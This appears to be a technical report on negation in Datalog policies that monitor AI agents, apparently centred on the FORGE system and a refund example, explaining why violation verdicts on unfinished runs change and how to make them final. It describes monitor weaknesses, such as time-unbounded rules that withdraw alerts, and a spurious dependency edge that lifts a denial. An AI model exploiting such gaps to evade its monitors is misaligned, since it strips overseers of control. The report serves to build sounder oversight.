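# Negation in Datalog rules over unfinished agent runs: why violation verdicts change and how to make them final

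## Background: Datalog negation and the record of a run in progress

Datalog is a declarative language for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts, which describe individual items of data, and rules, which describe what follows from them. An engine works out every consequence. The language resembles a small part of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. It has constants but, unlike Prolog, no function symbols (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*), so a program cannot keep building larger terms out of smaller ones.

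Engineers now enforce Datalog policies on live AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as an order database or a payment service. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that does this, FORGE. FORGE first circulated in February 2026 as PCAS, a name that *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on a related system, also uses for it.

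Many requirements on an agent concern something missing, such as a refund that nobody approved or a payment that no receipt followed. A rule for such a requirement needs `not`, which in Datalog assumes that the database is complete. While an agent is still working, the database holds only what has happened so far, so a rule can report a violation that the next event removes.

### Facts, rules and recursion

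A *run* is one execution of an agent, from its first event to its end. Its *trace* is the ordered record of its events: messages, tool calls and tool results. A recorder puts a trace into Datalog by writing one or more facts for each event. The program below describes an agent that reads a web page, writes a summary and sends an email.

```
call(e1, read_webpage).
call(e2, write_summary).
call(e3, send_email).
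untrusted(e1).
depends_on(e2, e1).
depends_on(e3, e2).

tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
tainted_email(E) :- call(E, send_email), tainted(E).
```

The first six lines are facts and the last three are rules. `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter is a variable. The part of a rule to the left of `:-` is its head, and the part to the right is its body. Here the recorder supplies `call`, `untrusted` and `depends_on`. The other two, `tainted` and `tainted_email`, are derived predicates, which hold only where some rule produces them.

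The second rule for `tainted` is recursive because `tainted` appears in both its head and its body. An engine evaluates the rules in repeated passes. It derives `tainted(e1)` from `untrusted(e1)`, then `tainted(e2)` from `tainted(e1)` and `depends_on(e2, e1)`. The next pass adds `tainted(e3)`, and the one after that adds `tainted_email(e3)`. A further pass adds nothing, so the engine stops. The same two rules for `tainted` would follow a chain of a thousand events, which is why Palumbo and colleagues use a similar pair to check whether text from an untrusted source may have influenced an email.

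Each condition in this program requires something to be present, so adding facts can produce new conclusions but never remove one. Logicians call such inference monotonic. A textbook section titled *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives this definition and adds that rules with negation as failure are not monotonic.

### What "not" means

Palumbo and colleagues illustrate negation with a policy that blocks a call to a protected interface when no approval is present:

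```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The database has no facts stating that an approval is missing, so the engine concludes `not HasApproval(a)` when it cannot derive `HasApproval(a)` from the recorded facts and the rules. This is *negation as failure*, which Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described as an inference rule that yields not-P if every possible proof of P fails.

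A failed proof of P does not ordinarily refute P, so this step needs a justification. Clark justified it with what he called the completed database, which strengthens "if" in the rules to "if and only if". Suppose the only rule for `approved` makes an order approved if the record contains an approval of it. In the completed database, an order with no approval on record is unapproved by ordinary logic. Clark showed that every negative conclusion drawn using negation as failure follows logically from the completed database.

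Strengthening "if" to "if and only if" requires every true fact of the relevant kind to be recorded or derivable. Reiter (1977) named this condition the *closed-world assumption* in *On Closed World Data Bases*. In his example, a school has four teachers, a to d, and a table shows that a and b teach student B. Under plain logic, we can't conclude from the table that c or d does not teach B, because a missing row is not evidence that the fact is false. Under the closed-world assumption, we can conclude that c and d do not teach B.

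The convention saves a lot of writing because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Without it, a school would have to list every pair of teacher and student in which the teacher does not teach the student. Similarly, a trace of six events takes six lines, but a list of the events that did not occur would be endless. However, as Reiter wrote, the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". If the school does not know whether a teaches student C, it must not leave the row out, because readers would conclude that a does not.

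He also found that the assumption can contradict the data. For example, a log might record "supervisor 1 or supervisor 2 approved" without recording which. It can't be proved from the log that supervisor 1 approved, so the assumption makes that claim false. It makes the claim about supervisor 2 false for the same reason. Together, these conclusions mean that neither approved, which contradicts the log. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, where each clause has at most one positive conclusion. Datalog facts and rules without negation have that form. His result does not cover rules that contain `not`, which need a further restriction.

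### Stratified negation and the single answer

The trouble with unrestricted negation shows up in two lines:

```
allowed(X) :- requested(X), not blocked(X).
blocked(X) :- requested(X), not allowed(X).
```

If somebody requests a refund, "allowed and not blocked" and "blocked and not allowed" both fit the two rules, and nothing in the program favours either outcome. A rule of the form `a :- not a` is worse because, under its completion, `a` holds exactly when it does not.

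In 1988 Apt, Blair and Walker, in *Towards a Theory of Declarative Knowledge*, set out a class of programs without this defect. Their principle is that a rule should negate only predicates whose meaning is already fixed. A program P is *stratified* if its author can divide it into layers, or strata, P₁ to Pₙ, that meet two conditions:

- if a rule in Pᵢ uses a predicate without `not`, all the rules for that predicate lie in P₁ to Pᵢ;
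- if a rule in Pᵢ uses a predicate under `not`, all the rules for that predicate lie strictly below Pᵢ.

We can test for stratification mechanically by drawing an arrow from the predicate in each rule's head to every predicate in its body, and marking the arrow negative if `not` precedes that body predicate. The program is stratified exactly when no cycle contains a negative arrow. The two rules about `allowed` and `blocked` fail this test because they form a cycle of two negative arrows.

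An engine evaluates a stratified program from the bottom up. For any set of facts I, let T(I) be the heads of all rule instances whose bodies hold in I. Starting from the recorded facts, the engine repeatedly applies T for the rules of P₁ and adds the results until nothing new appears. It then does the same for P₂, starting from all the facts it has so far, and so on to Pₙ. When it reaches a condition such as `not approved(17)`, the layer that defines `approved` is complete. No later step can add `approved(17)`, so the condition's truth value stays fixed for the rest of the evaluation.

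A stratified Datalog program therefore has exactly one answer on any finite database. Evaluation ends because, without function symbols, finitely many constants can form only finitely many facts. For example, a predicate with two arguments over a hundred constants has at most 10,000 instances. Each pass adds at least one fact or finishes the layer. The order in which an engine tries the rules within a layer doesn't affect the result, because every negated condition there already has its value and new facts can only make more of the other conditions true. The same program can sometimes be divided into layers in several ways, and Apt and colleagues proved that they all give the same result.

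Palumbo and colleagues give this property as a reason for choosing Datalog, since a monitor needs a verdict before a tool call goes ahead. For a fixed policy, evaluation time grows polynomially with the size of the database. When a policy calls outside code, as FORGE allows for tasks such as string processing, the argument for termination holds only if that code cannot keep producing new values forever.

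### A definite answer about an unfinished run

Let D₁ be the database after a run's first event, D₂ after its second, and so on up to Dₙ at the end. The theorem applies to each, so a stratified program gives exactly one answer on D₃, and that answer is correct for D₃. But a rule about refunds without approval was probably written with Dₙ in mind. Evaluated on D₃, `not approved(17)` means only that the first three events include no approval of order 17. A reader of the resulting alert will easily take it to mean that the whole run has no such approval, which nobody can know at that point.

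If the recorder misses nothing, the record of a run in progress contains everything that has happened so far, but not what happens later. The closed-world assumption is therefore sound for concluding that an event has not happened yet, but not for concluding that it never happens in the run. Datalog uses `not` for both, and neither the syntax nor the stratification test shows which one a rule depends on.

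Data streams raise the same problem. Van Noort, Ongenae and Bonte (2025) observe in *On Syntactical Simplification of Temporal Operators in Negation-free MTL* that a fact missing from a stream may not have arrived yet. They compare this to a waiter who finds no reservation under a guest's name and concludes that the guest has none, when the list is out of date. They therefore study a temporal logic without negation. Most people who write agent policies cannot give up negation, because they want to detect when an approval is missing.

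Some vocabulary makes the problem exact. A *prefix* is the part of a trace recorded so far, and an *extension* of a prefix is a longer trace that begins with it. A *verdict* is the result that the rules give for a requirement on a given prefix; in plain Datalog it is either "violation" or "no violation", though monitoring tools also use verdicts with more than two values. Write V(u) for the verdict on a prefix u. Then:

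- V(u) is *final* if V(w) = V(u) for every extension w of u;
- V(u) is *provisional* if V(w) ≠ V(u) for at least one extension w of u.

Every verdict is either provisional or final. Which one it is depends on the prefix of the record being checked, so the same rule can give provisional verdicts early in a run and final ones later. For example, if an agent must never email an address outside the company, "no violation" is provisional before any such email, since the agent may still send one. Once the record contains one, "violation" is final, because the recorder only adds events and never removes them.

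The definition also depends on which extensions are possible. A *session-end event* is a recorded event that marks the end of the run, and the recorder adds nothing after it. A prefix that ends with this event has no extensions, so every verdict on it is final. If a run has stopped producing events but has no session-end event, more events may follow, so the pause alone does not make a verdict final.

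### The refund run and rules A, B and C

The rest of this report uses the example of a six-event run in which a shop's agent handles a refund. One recorder logs all the events in a single sequence.

| Position | Event | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a refund on order 17 | `refund_request(1, 17).` |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order | `lookup_order(2, 17).` |
| 3 | The agent refunds 50 dollars | `issue_refund(3, 17, 50).` |
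| 4 | The agent sends the customer a confirmation | `send_confirmation(4, 17).` |
| 5 | A supervisor's approval of order 17 arrives | `approval(5, 17).` |
| 6 | The session ends | `session_end(6).` |

The first argument of each fact is the event's position in the trace. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so rules about "earlier" and "later" have to compare these positions as numbers. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for FORGE's policies. An underscore in the rules below stands for any value.

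```
% Rule A: a refund with no approval anywhere in the trace
approved(O) :- approval(_, O).
violation_a(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approved(O).
```

% Rule B: a refund with no earlier approval
approved_before(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), approval(S, O), S < T.
violation_b(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approved_before(T, O).

% Rule C: a refund with no later confirmation
confirmed_after(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), send_confirmation(S, O), S > T.
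violation_c(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not confirmed_after(T, O).
```

Rule A's verdict on a refund is "violation" if the engine derives `violation_a(T, O)` for that refund, and "no violation" otherwise. Rules B and C work the same way. An instruction such as "refunds need approval" fits both A and B, so whoever translates it into Datalog has to find out whether the shop accepts approval after the refund has been paid.

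Each rule has a helper predicate, and the helpers are there for a reason. An author in a hurry might write rule B in one line:

```
violation_b(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), not approval(S, O), S < T.
```

The variable S now occurs only under `not` and in a comparison, so no recorded fact supplies its values. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (Doing and Wisnesky, 2024) illustrates the general problem with a query for pairs of people of whom one is *not* the father of the other. The result depends on who counts as a person, which the table of fathers does not specify. A query is called domain independent if its result depends only on the tables. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a query has this property, but simple syntactic restrictions guarantee it. The usual restriction in Datalog is that every variable under `not` must also occur in a positive condition of the same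 rule, and engines commonly reject rules that violate it.

Rule B is meant to flag a refund when *no* earlier position in the trace holds an approval of the order. The one-line version would still be wrong if S ranged over the positions in the trace, because it would flag a refund whenever *some* earlier position holds no approval, and the user's opening request is already such a position. The helper `approved_before` avoids this by first collecting the refunds that do have an earlier approval. The main rule then applies `not` to the values of T and O that `issue_refund` has already fixed.

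All three rules are stratified. The helpers are in the lower layer and the violation predicates are in the upper one, with no recursion. Each rule therefore has exactly one answer on each of the databases D₁ to D₆.

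## How verdicts change as events arrive, and how to find the rules responsible

Suppose the shop evaluates rules A, B and C after every event of the refund run, each time on the whole record so far. The table shows when the engine derives a violation for the refund at position 3.

| Events so far | Newest event | Rule A: no approval anywhere | Rule B: no earlier approval | Rule C: no later confirmation |
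|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund request | none | none | none |
| 2 | Order lookup | none | none | none |
| 3 | Refund of 50 dollars | violation | violation | violation |
| 4 | Confirmation | violation | violation | none |
| 5 | Approval | none | violation | none |
| 6 | Session end | none | violation | none |

All three rules report a violation as soon as the refund goes out. At position 4 the engine can derive `confirmed_after(3, 17)`, so rule C's violation disappears. At position 5 it can derive `approved(17)`, so rule A's disappears too. Rule B's remains because the approval at position 5 comes after the refund at position 3.

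Someone who reads only rule A's last verdict will conclude that nothing went wrong, although the agent paid the customer two events before the supervisor approved. If the shop requires approval before payment, rule A's verdicts are wrong from position 5 onward. If the shop accepts approval afterwards, the last verdict is right, but the alerts at positions 3 and 4 were premature.

If the agent issues a second refund on order 17 just before the session ends, rule C reports a violation again, because the only confirmation came before that refund. An agent that keeps refunding and confirming can switch rule C's alert on and off any number of times. Rules A and B report no violation for the second refund, because the approval at position 5 covers it under both. The shop may not want one approval to cover any number of refunds, but that is a gap in the requirement, unrelated to `not`.

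### Why a violation disappears

A *retraction* occurs when a violation that the engine derived on an earlier prefix disappears. Rules A and C both produce retractions, for different reasons.

Rule C retracts its verdict because it treats a confirmation that the agent has not yet sent as one it will never send. Once the agent has issued the refund, it must send the customer a confirmation. This is a *pending obligation*, a required follow-up that an event has triggered but that has not yet occurred. No rewording of the condition can settle the verdict at position 3, because the answer depends on what the agent does next.

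Cruz-Filipe, Gaspar and Nunes (2019), in *Hypothetical answers to continuous queries over data streams*, separate such cases from settled ones. In their example, three consecutive high temperature readings from a wind turbine mean that it malfunctioned at the time of the first. After one high reading, their method outputs the malfunction as a possible answer and lists the two high readings still needed to confirm it. The method removes the next high reading from the list when it arrives, and drops the answer if it doesn't arrive. Plain Datalog has no such intermediate state, so rule C can only report a violation or nothing.

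Rule A retracts because its negated condition has no time bound. Its helper accepts an approval either before or after the refund. An author who meant "before" but left out the comparison `S < T` would write this same rule, and might not notice the mistake for a long time. Palumbo and colleagues give an airline policy that denies a booking with checked bags under the condition `not UserRequestedBags()`, which also has no time bound. FORGE evaluates the policy just before the booking goes through, when "not requested" and "not requested before the booking" mean the same thing. If the customer asked for bags after the booking, an auditor who ran an equivalent rule over the finished log would no longer find the violation.

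Retractions are harder to trace when the violation rule itself contains no `not`. The simplest case is a derived predicate with a negation inside it:

```
unapproved(O) :- refund_request(_, O), not approved(O).
violation(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), unapproved(O).
```

The second line looks as safe as the taint rules, but it retracts just as rule A does.

"For all" conditions hide a negation as well. Datalog has no symbol for "every", so an author who wants to say that every returned item has passed inspection has to say that no item has failed to:

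```
uninspected(O) :- returned_item(_, O, I), not inspected(O, I).
all_inspected(O) :- refund_request(_, O), not uninspected(O).
```

If the customer returns another item, `all_inspected(O)` stops holding until someone inspects that item. Before the customer has returned anything, it holds for every order with a refund request, which is rarely what the rule's author intended. SQL has the same problem. *Query Languages and Data Models for Database Sequences and Data Streams* (Law, Wang and Zaniolo, 2004) lists `NOT IN`, `NOT EXISTS`, `ALL` and `EXCEPT` as constructs that need the whole input before they can return a result.

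The last common disguise is the "latest value" rule:

```
superseded(T, O) :- status(T, O, _), status(U, O, _), U > T.
current_status(O, X) :- status(T, O, X), not superseded(T, O).
```

A status is current if no later one replaces it, so each new status can remove the conclusion drawn from the old one. Similarly, each new value can replace the previous result of a built-in function such as maximum or average. A rule that only checks whether a total has passed a limit can avoid this problem. *Relational Languages and Data Models for Continuous Queries* (Law, Wang and Zaniolo, 2011) gives the example of departments whose salaries add up to more than a fixed amount. If all salaries are positive, hiring another employee can add a department to the list but never remove one. In the same way, a rule that flags an agent once its refunds exceed 1,000 dollars will not withdraw the flag unless the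 recorder logs a cancelled refund as a negative amount.

### Blocking too much and permitting too much

The harm from a premature `not` depends on the decision that it supports. FORGE policies derive two kinds of decision, `Deny(a)` and `Allow(a)`. A denial overrides a permission, and if the engine derives neither, a default that the operator has chosen applies. The shop could use either kind for refunds:

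```
deny(T, O)  :- attempt_refund(T, O), not approved(O).
allow(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), not flagged(O).
```

Here `flagged` holds for an order once a fraud check has reported it. If the agent attempts a refund just before the approval arrives, the deny rule blocks a refund that would have been acceptable a minute later. The allow rule lets a refund through while the fraud check is still running, even if the check flags the order a minute later. The agent can retry a blocked refund, but the shop may not be able to recover money it has paid out.

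It is not enough to look at the head of the rule, because a `not` further down can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose the shop exempts some orders from approval:

```
exempt(O) :- trusted_customer(O), not exemption_revoked(O).
deny(T, O) :- attempt_refund(T, O), not approved(O), not exempt(O).
```

Until the revocation arrives, the order counts as exempt and the engine derives no denial. This is a deny rule that permits too much. What matters is the number of `not`s between the missing event and the decision, with zero counted as even:

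| The missing event supports | Even number of `not`s | Odd number of `not`s |
|---|---|---|
| a deny decision | permits too much | blocks too much |
| an allow decision | blocks too much, if the default is to deny | permits too much |

Decisions disappear only in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, the event's arrival adds a decision that was missing.

FORGE's dependency graph records which events may have influenced which, and the same count shows that a superfluous edge in it can remove a denial as well as add one. Palumbo and colleagues call such edges conservative, on the grounds that they can only lead to more blocking. This is true of their taint policy, where an edge carries taint towards a denial, but they also want policies that permit a call only if its causal history contains an approval. If `HasApproval(a)` follows the edges back to an approval and the deny rule negates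 it, a superfluous edge to an unrelated approval lifts the denial.

Blocking too much also does harm, though enforcing a policy can either raise or lower task success. On the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through injected instructions, the provenance policy reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Neither result separates the effect of negated rules from that of the rest of the policy, but they show that an operator cannot assume that a denial followed by a retry does no harm.

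### Monotone in the facts and monotone in the trace

Rule B contains a `not` but never retracts a verdict in the refund run. Explaining this requires two notions of monotonicity, which the database literature usually defines for different settings.

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) defines a program P as monotonic if P(S) ⊆ P(T) for any input sets S ⊆ T. The taint rules have this property because new facts never remove their conclusions. This report calls such rules *monotone in the facts*. Rule B is not monotone in the facts. The engine derives `violation_b(3, 17)` from the database D₃, but inserting `approval(2, 17)` gives the refund an earlier approval, so the engine no longer derives the violation.

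No run can produce that change, though, because the recorder gives each new event the next free position. An approval that arrives after the refund therefore has position 4 or higher. Rule B's helper, `approved_before(3, 17)`, matches only approvals at positions below 3, and those positions are already filled.

A rule is *monotone in the trace* if every violation that the engine derives on a prefix is also derivable on every extension of that prefix. In symbols, if Viol(u) is the set of violations on prefix u:

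Viol(u) ⊆ Viol(w) for every prefix u and every extension w of u.

Every rule that is monotone in the facts is also monotone in the trace, because the database for an extension contains all the facts in the database for the prefix. The converse is false, since Rule B is monotone in the trace but not in the facts. Its violations are final as long as the recorder writes every event in its proper place, with no late or missing records. A rule that is monotone in the facts keeps its violations even when events arrive in the wrong order.

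For unfinished records, we therefore need rules to be monotone in the trace. Banning `not` would reject far too many rules. For example, "no approval before the refund" and "no identity check before the address change" both contain a negation, but both can give final violations.

Law and colleagues prove that if a function is monotone when its input grows at the end, it is also monotone when its input grows anywhere. This doesn't contradict the point above, because the result covers only functions that ignore the order of their input. Rule B depends on the order, since its violation disappears if the refund and the approval swap places.

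Monotonicity in the trace makes violations final, but it does not make "no violation" final. Consider a rule that flags a refund if the customer later disputes the original charge with the bank:

```
violation_d(T, O) :- issue_refund(T, O, _), chargeback(S, O), S > T.
```

It contains no `not` and never retracts an alert, yet an alert about the refund at position 3 may first appear at position 40. For streams in time order, Law and colleagues use a stricter definition of monotonicity that also excludes such late additions. Their example is a function that returns every value except the largest. On the values 6, 5, 4 and 8, it can release the 6 only after the 8 arrives, so the 6 comes out after the 5 and the 4. The function is monotone on sets but not on time-ordered streams.

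Rule B meets even the stricter definition. Once a refund is recorded, no event can be added before it, so the verdict on that refund is final, whether it is "violation" or "no violation". Another refund can still add a violation to the run.

### A test for individual rules

An author can read the program, without running it, to find the rules whose conclusions may be retracted. The test uses the dependency graph from the stratification check, which has ordinary and negative arrows.

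1. **Check that the recorder only adds facts.** FORGE's databases include facts about user roles and file classifications. If an administrator changes a role by overwriting the old fact, even a rule without `not` can lose a violation. The recorder should log the change as a new event instead.
2. **Mark the polarity of each predicate.** Give the violation predicate a plus sign and follow the arrows. An ordinary arrow passes the sign on unchanged, and a negative arrow reverses it. A predicate that several paths reach may end up with both signs. Stop when no predicate gains a new sign. If no recorded predicate has a minus sign, the rule is monotone in the facts and the test is over.
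3. **Check the time interval behind each minus sign.** Find the `not` that produced the sign and ask at which positions the events underneath it can occur. The interval is closed if a condition outside the `not` requires an event at some position T, and only events at or before T count. It is also closed if the rule requires the session-end event. Otherwise it is open.
4. **Classify the rule.** If every interval from step 3 is closed, the rule is monotone in the trace. If any interval is open, treat its violations as provisional until something closes the interval.

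Here is the result for rules A, B and C, with the taint rules for comparison:

| Rule | Recorded predicates with a minus sign | Positions that count | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tainted_email` | none | | | monotone in the facts |
| A | `approval` | any | open | violations provisional |
| B | `approval` | before T | closed | monotone in the trace |
| | `issue_refund` | T itself | closed | |
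| C | `send_confirmation` | after T | open | violations provisional |
| | `issue_refund` | T itself | closed | |

In rules B and C, `issue_refund` has both signs because the violation rule uses it directly and the helper uses it again under `not`. The second use is harmless because it refers to the refund that the violation rule has already found, so no future event can affect it.

Rules A and C are in the same class, but they need different repairs. If the shop does not accept approval after payment, adding `S < T` to rule A's helper closes the interval and turns rule A into rule B. If the shop does accept late approval, the approval is a pending obligation like the confirmation in rule C, and no comparison with T can make the violation final at position 3.

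The test also catches the disguised negations. In the "latest value" rule, `status` gets a minus sign through `superseded`, and the condition `U > T` gives its interval no upper bound. The latest status *before a given refund* passes because the refund's position provides one. `UserRequestedBags()` fails because it has no argument for a position. In a live FORGE check, the moment of evaluation serves as the missing upper bound.

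Step 2 can run automatically, and step 3 can too if authors write time bounds as plain comparisons between positions. If a bound is in external code, someone has to read that code.

An author can check whether a permission can disappear by running the test from `Allow` instead of the violation predicate. If a policy defines both permissions and violations, the test should be run from each predicate.

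### The theorems behind the test

A theorem about data streams implies that no engine can report rule A's violations early and never have to withdraw one. A database that answers a query over a stream can't wait for all the input, because the stream may never end. Researchers therefore distinguished blocking operators, which return nothing until they detect the end of the input, from nonblocking ones, which return results as the input arrives. They had long noticed that the nonblocking operators seemed to be the monotone ones. Law and colleagues stated and proved this in 2004, having found no earlier proof or formal statement of it.

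Let Sʲ be the first j elements of a sequence S, and let Gʲ(S) be everything an operator G has output after reading them. G is nonblocking if Gʲ(S) = G(Sʲ) for every j, so its output so far is always the full, correct answer for the input so far. By the theorem, a nonblocking operator can compute a function on sequences if and only if the function is monotone with respect to prefixes.

To prove the first direction, suppose G is nonblocking. Its answer for a prefix is what it has output by that point, and an operator cannot take output back, so the answer for a longer input must begin with the answer for the prefix. For the converse, suppose a function is monotone. After each new element, an operator can compute the function on everything received so far and output only the new part. Because the function is monotone, the operator never has to withdraw earlier output. Law and colleagues' 2011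 paper extends the theorem to streams ordered by timestamps, the case closest to a trace with numbered events.

Rule A computes a set difference by subtracting the refunds on approved orders from all refunds. Adding to the subtracted set can only shrink the result, so no refund can safely appear in the result until that set is complete. The shop must therefore choose between early alerts from rule A and permanent ones. Rule B also computes a set difference, but the set it subtracts for each refund is complete by the time that refund occurs.

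The theorem assumes that events reach the monitor in order. This assumption fails when several machines log events and exchange them over a network, and a second theorem applies. Hellerstein and Alvaro introduce the second theorem with two problems about graphs spread across machines.

The first example is deadlock detection. Database transactions sometimes wait for each other in a circle, so none can proceed. Each machine stores some of the "waits for" links and sends copies to the others. A machine can report a deadlock as soon as it finds a complete circle, because further links can't break the circle.

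The other is garbage collection, which frees the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach. A machine may hold an object and have no record of a path to it from the program's starting point, but a link stored on another machine could complete such a path. The machine must therefore check with all the others before it deletes the object. Detecting a tainted email is like detecting a deadlock because finding one path is enough, while detecting an unapproved refund is like detecting garbage because only a complete search can establish that no approval exists.

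The general statement is the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", which says that the monotonic programs are exactly those that several machines can run consistently without coordination. A program is consistent if it gives the same results regardless of the order in which messages arrive. Coordination is communication beyond what moving the data requires, such as waiting for every machine to report that it has nothing more to send. Hellerstein presented the idea as a conjecture in 2010. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* (2010) proved that, in the kind of network it studies, only monotonic queries can be computed without coordination. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives a more general proof in both directions.

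"Monotonic" in CALM means monotone in the facts, so rule B does not qualify. Suppose one machine logs approvals, another logs refunds, and a monitor receives both logs over a network. A refund may reach the monitor before the approval that preceded it, and rule B then reports a violation that it later withdraws. To prevent this, the monitor must confirm that it has received every event up to the refund's position, and by the theorem it cannot always do so without coordination. In the refund run, a single recorder writes all events in sequence, which provides this confirmation and makes rule B safe.

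The strict "only if" in CALM depends on the information available to each machine. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) shows that if machines can infer that certain facts are absent, some programs that look non-monotone also run without coordination. Rule B works the same way once the earlier positions are known to be complete. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) reports that the "only if" direction also fails when machines proceed in synchronised rounds and broadcast their data. In both cases, machines get information about absent facts that an ordinary asynchronous network does not provide.

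### What the test cannot decide

Every rule that passes the test is safe, but the test also rejects some safe rules. No refinement can remove all of these false alarms, because no algorithm can decide for every stratified Datalog program whether it is monotone.

This follows from a known result about comparing queries. Let `q1` and `q2` be two Datalog queries without `not`, and let `switched_off` be a recorded event that neither of them uses. Consider this rule:

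```
violation(X) :- q1(X), not q2(X), not switched_off.
```

If every answer to `q1` is also an answer to `q2` on every database, the rule never derives a violation, so it has none to retract and is monotone. If `q1` has an answer that `q2` lacks on some database, the rule derives a violation there, and a `switched_off` event then removes it. The rule is therefore monotone exactly when `q2` contains `q1`. *Stream Reasoning in Temporal Datalog* (Ronca, Kaminski and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1993 result by Shmueli that containment between recursive Datalog queries is undecidable. An algorithm that tested monotonicity would also decide containment, so no such algorithm can exist. The argument applies to both kinds of monotonicity, since a recorder could log the facts of any finite database one by one and then add `switched_off`.

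The polarity test raises false alarms even on ordinary rules. For example, a rule can compute the items common to two sets R₁ and R₂ as R₁ − (R₁ − R₂). Adding items to either set never removes a common item, but the test raises an alarm because it gives R₁ both a positive and a negative sign. The rule's author can avoid this alarm by writing the rule as a join, without `not`.

Law and colleagues give a harder example, a rule that merges overlapping time intervals into longer ones. The shop might use such a rule to check that a supervisor was always on duty from the opening of a session until a refund. Without recursion, the rule needs two nested negations. A stretch of time counts if no gap interrupts it, and a gap is an end point that no other interval covers. Adding intervals can only close gaps, so the rule is monotone. Law and colleagues prove that no non-recursive version can avoid negation,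 because a fixed number of joins can connect only a fixed number of intervals. A recursive version needs no negation because it repeatedly merges two intervals that touch or overlap.

Recursion cannot always replace negation. *Relational transducers for declarative networking* cites a result by Afrati, Cosmadakis and Yannakakis that some monotone queries cannot be written in Datalog without negation, even some that can be computed in polynomial time. Anyone who needs such a query has to keep the `not` and prove by hand that the rule never retracts a verdict.

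Sometimes the test raises a false alarm because the program leaves out relevant information. For example, if every refund amount is positive, an agent's refund total can only grow. The rule's author may know that the amounts are positive, but the test does not have that information. The false alarm usually causes a delay, because the shop treats a final violation as provisional and waits for confirmation it does not need. Where waiting is dangerous, the rule deserves a closer look.

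An author may also want to know how long to wait before an answer is final. Ronca and colleagues study this for Datalog with time points and no negation, where later data can still change answers about earlier times. In a version of the turbine example, the malfunction at the first high reading can be derived only two steps later, so a list of malfunctions is complete only after that delay. Whether a given delay is long enough for every possible stream is undecidable in general. For queries without recursion it is decidable, but no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

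Asking about one particular history instead of all possible streams gives a better result. An algorithm can always decide whether any future input could still change the answers for a given time point. For a fixed query, the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the history, and so does the running time if the query is non-recursive and meets mild further conditions.

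## Which requirements can be settled before the run ends

The polarity test applies to a rule as written, so it doesn't show whether a better rule could replace one that fails. Rule B can replace rule A if refunds need approval first, but no rewording makes rule C's early violations final. This difference comes from the requirements, so it would be the same in any rule language. Runtime verification, the study of how to check a system's behaviour while it runs, has precise terms for this difference.

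### Bad, good and ugly prefixes

A requirement sorts complete runs into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. For a given requirement, a prefix is

- *bad* if every complete run that begins with it violates the requirement;
- *good* if every complete run that begins with it satisfies the requirement;
- *ugly* if no continuation, however long, ever makes it good or bad.

Many prefixes are none of the three. After the request and the lookup in the refund run, the agent has not yet broken the rule that approval must come before a refund, but the next event could break it.

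A requirement is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle the verdict. (AI safety researchers also use the word for how well people can follow a model's written reasoning.) The notion goes back to Pnueli and Zaks and to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) restates the definitions for traces that never end. These traces are a fair model of an agent that runs as a permanent service, and they show the differences between requirements most clearly.

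A rule can report a final violation without error only on a bad prefix. If a prefix is not bad, some complete run begins with it and satisfies the requirement. A rule that reports a violation on that prefix must either withdraw the violation later in that run or give the wrong answer.

### Safety and liveness

Temporal logic has short symbols for requirements about order. G φ, read "always φ", means that φ holds now and at every later position. F φ, read "eventually φ", means that φ holds now or at some later position. With → for "if ... then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", four typical requirements look like this:

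- No refund before approval: G(refund → approved_before), where `approved_before` is rule B's helper.
- Every refund is eventually confirmed: G(refund → F confirmation).
- Every refund is confirmed within three events: G(refund → F≤3 confirmation), where F≤3 looks only at the next three positions.
- A source is eventually cited and nothing is ever deleted: F citation ∧ G ¬deletion. This one might apply to an agent that writes a report from a folder of files.

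A requirement is a *safety* requirement if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. A *liveness* requirement has no bad prefixes, so every prefix can still continue in a way that satisfies it. "Safety" in this sense has little to do with danger. For example, "The agent eventually switches off the overheating machine" is a liveness requirement.

"No refund before approval" is a safety requirement, because any run that violates it contains a refund with no earlier approval. The prefix that ends with this refund is bad, since the recorder cannot insert an approval before it. In the refund run, the first bad prefix has length 3. No prefix is good while the shop has other orders, because the agent may refund an unapproved order at any time. The requirement is monitorable because one such refund would settle the verdict after any prefix.

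A requirement that constrains only what happened before each action is always a safety requirement. FORGE's policies are of this kind. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that these policies can require something to have happened before a call but cannot require something to happen after it.

"Every refund is eventually confirmed" is a liveness requirement. It has no bad prefix, because the agent can always satisfy it by confirming every waiting refund and never issuing another. It has no good prefix either, because the agent can always issue one more refund and never confirm it. Every prefix is therefore ugly, and the requirement is not monitorable on unending traces, so a monitor could watch forever without reaching a verdict.

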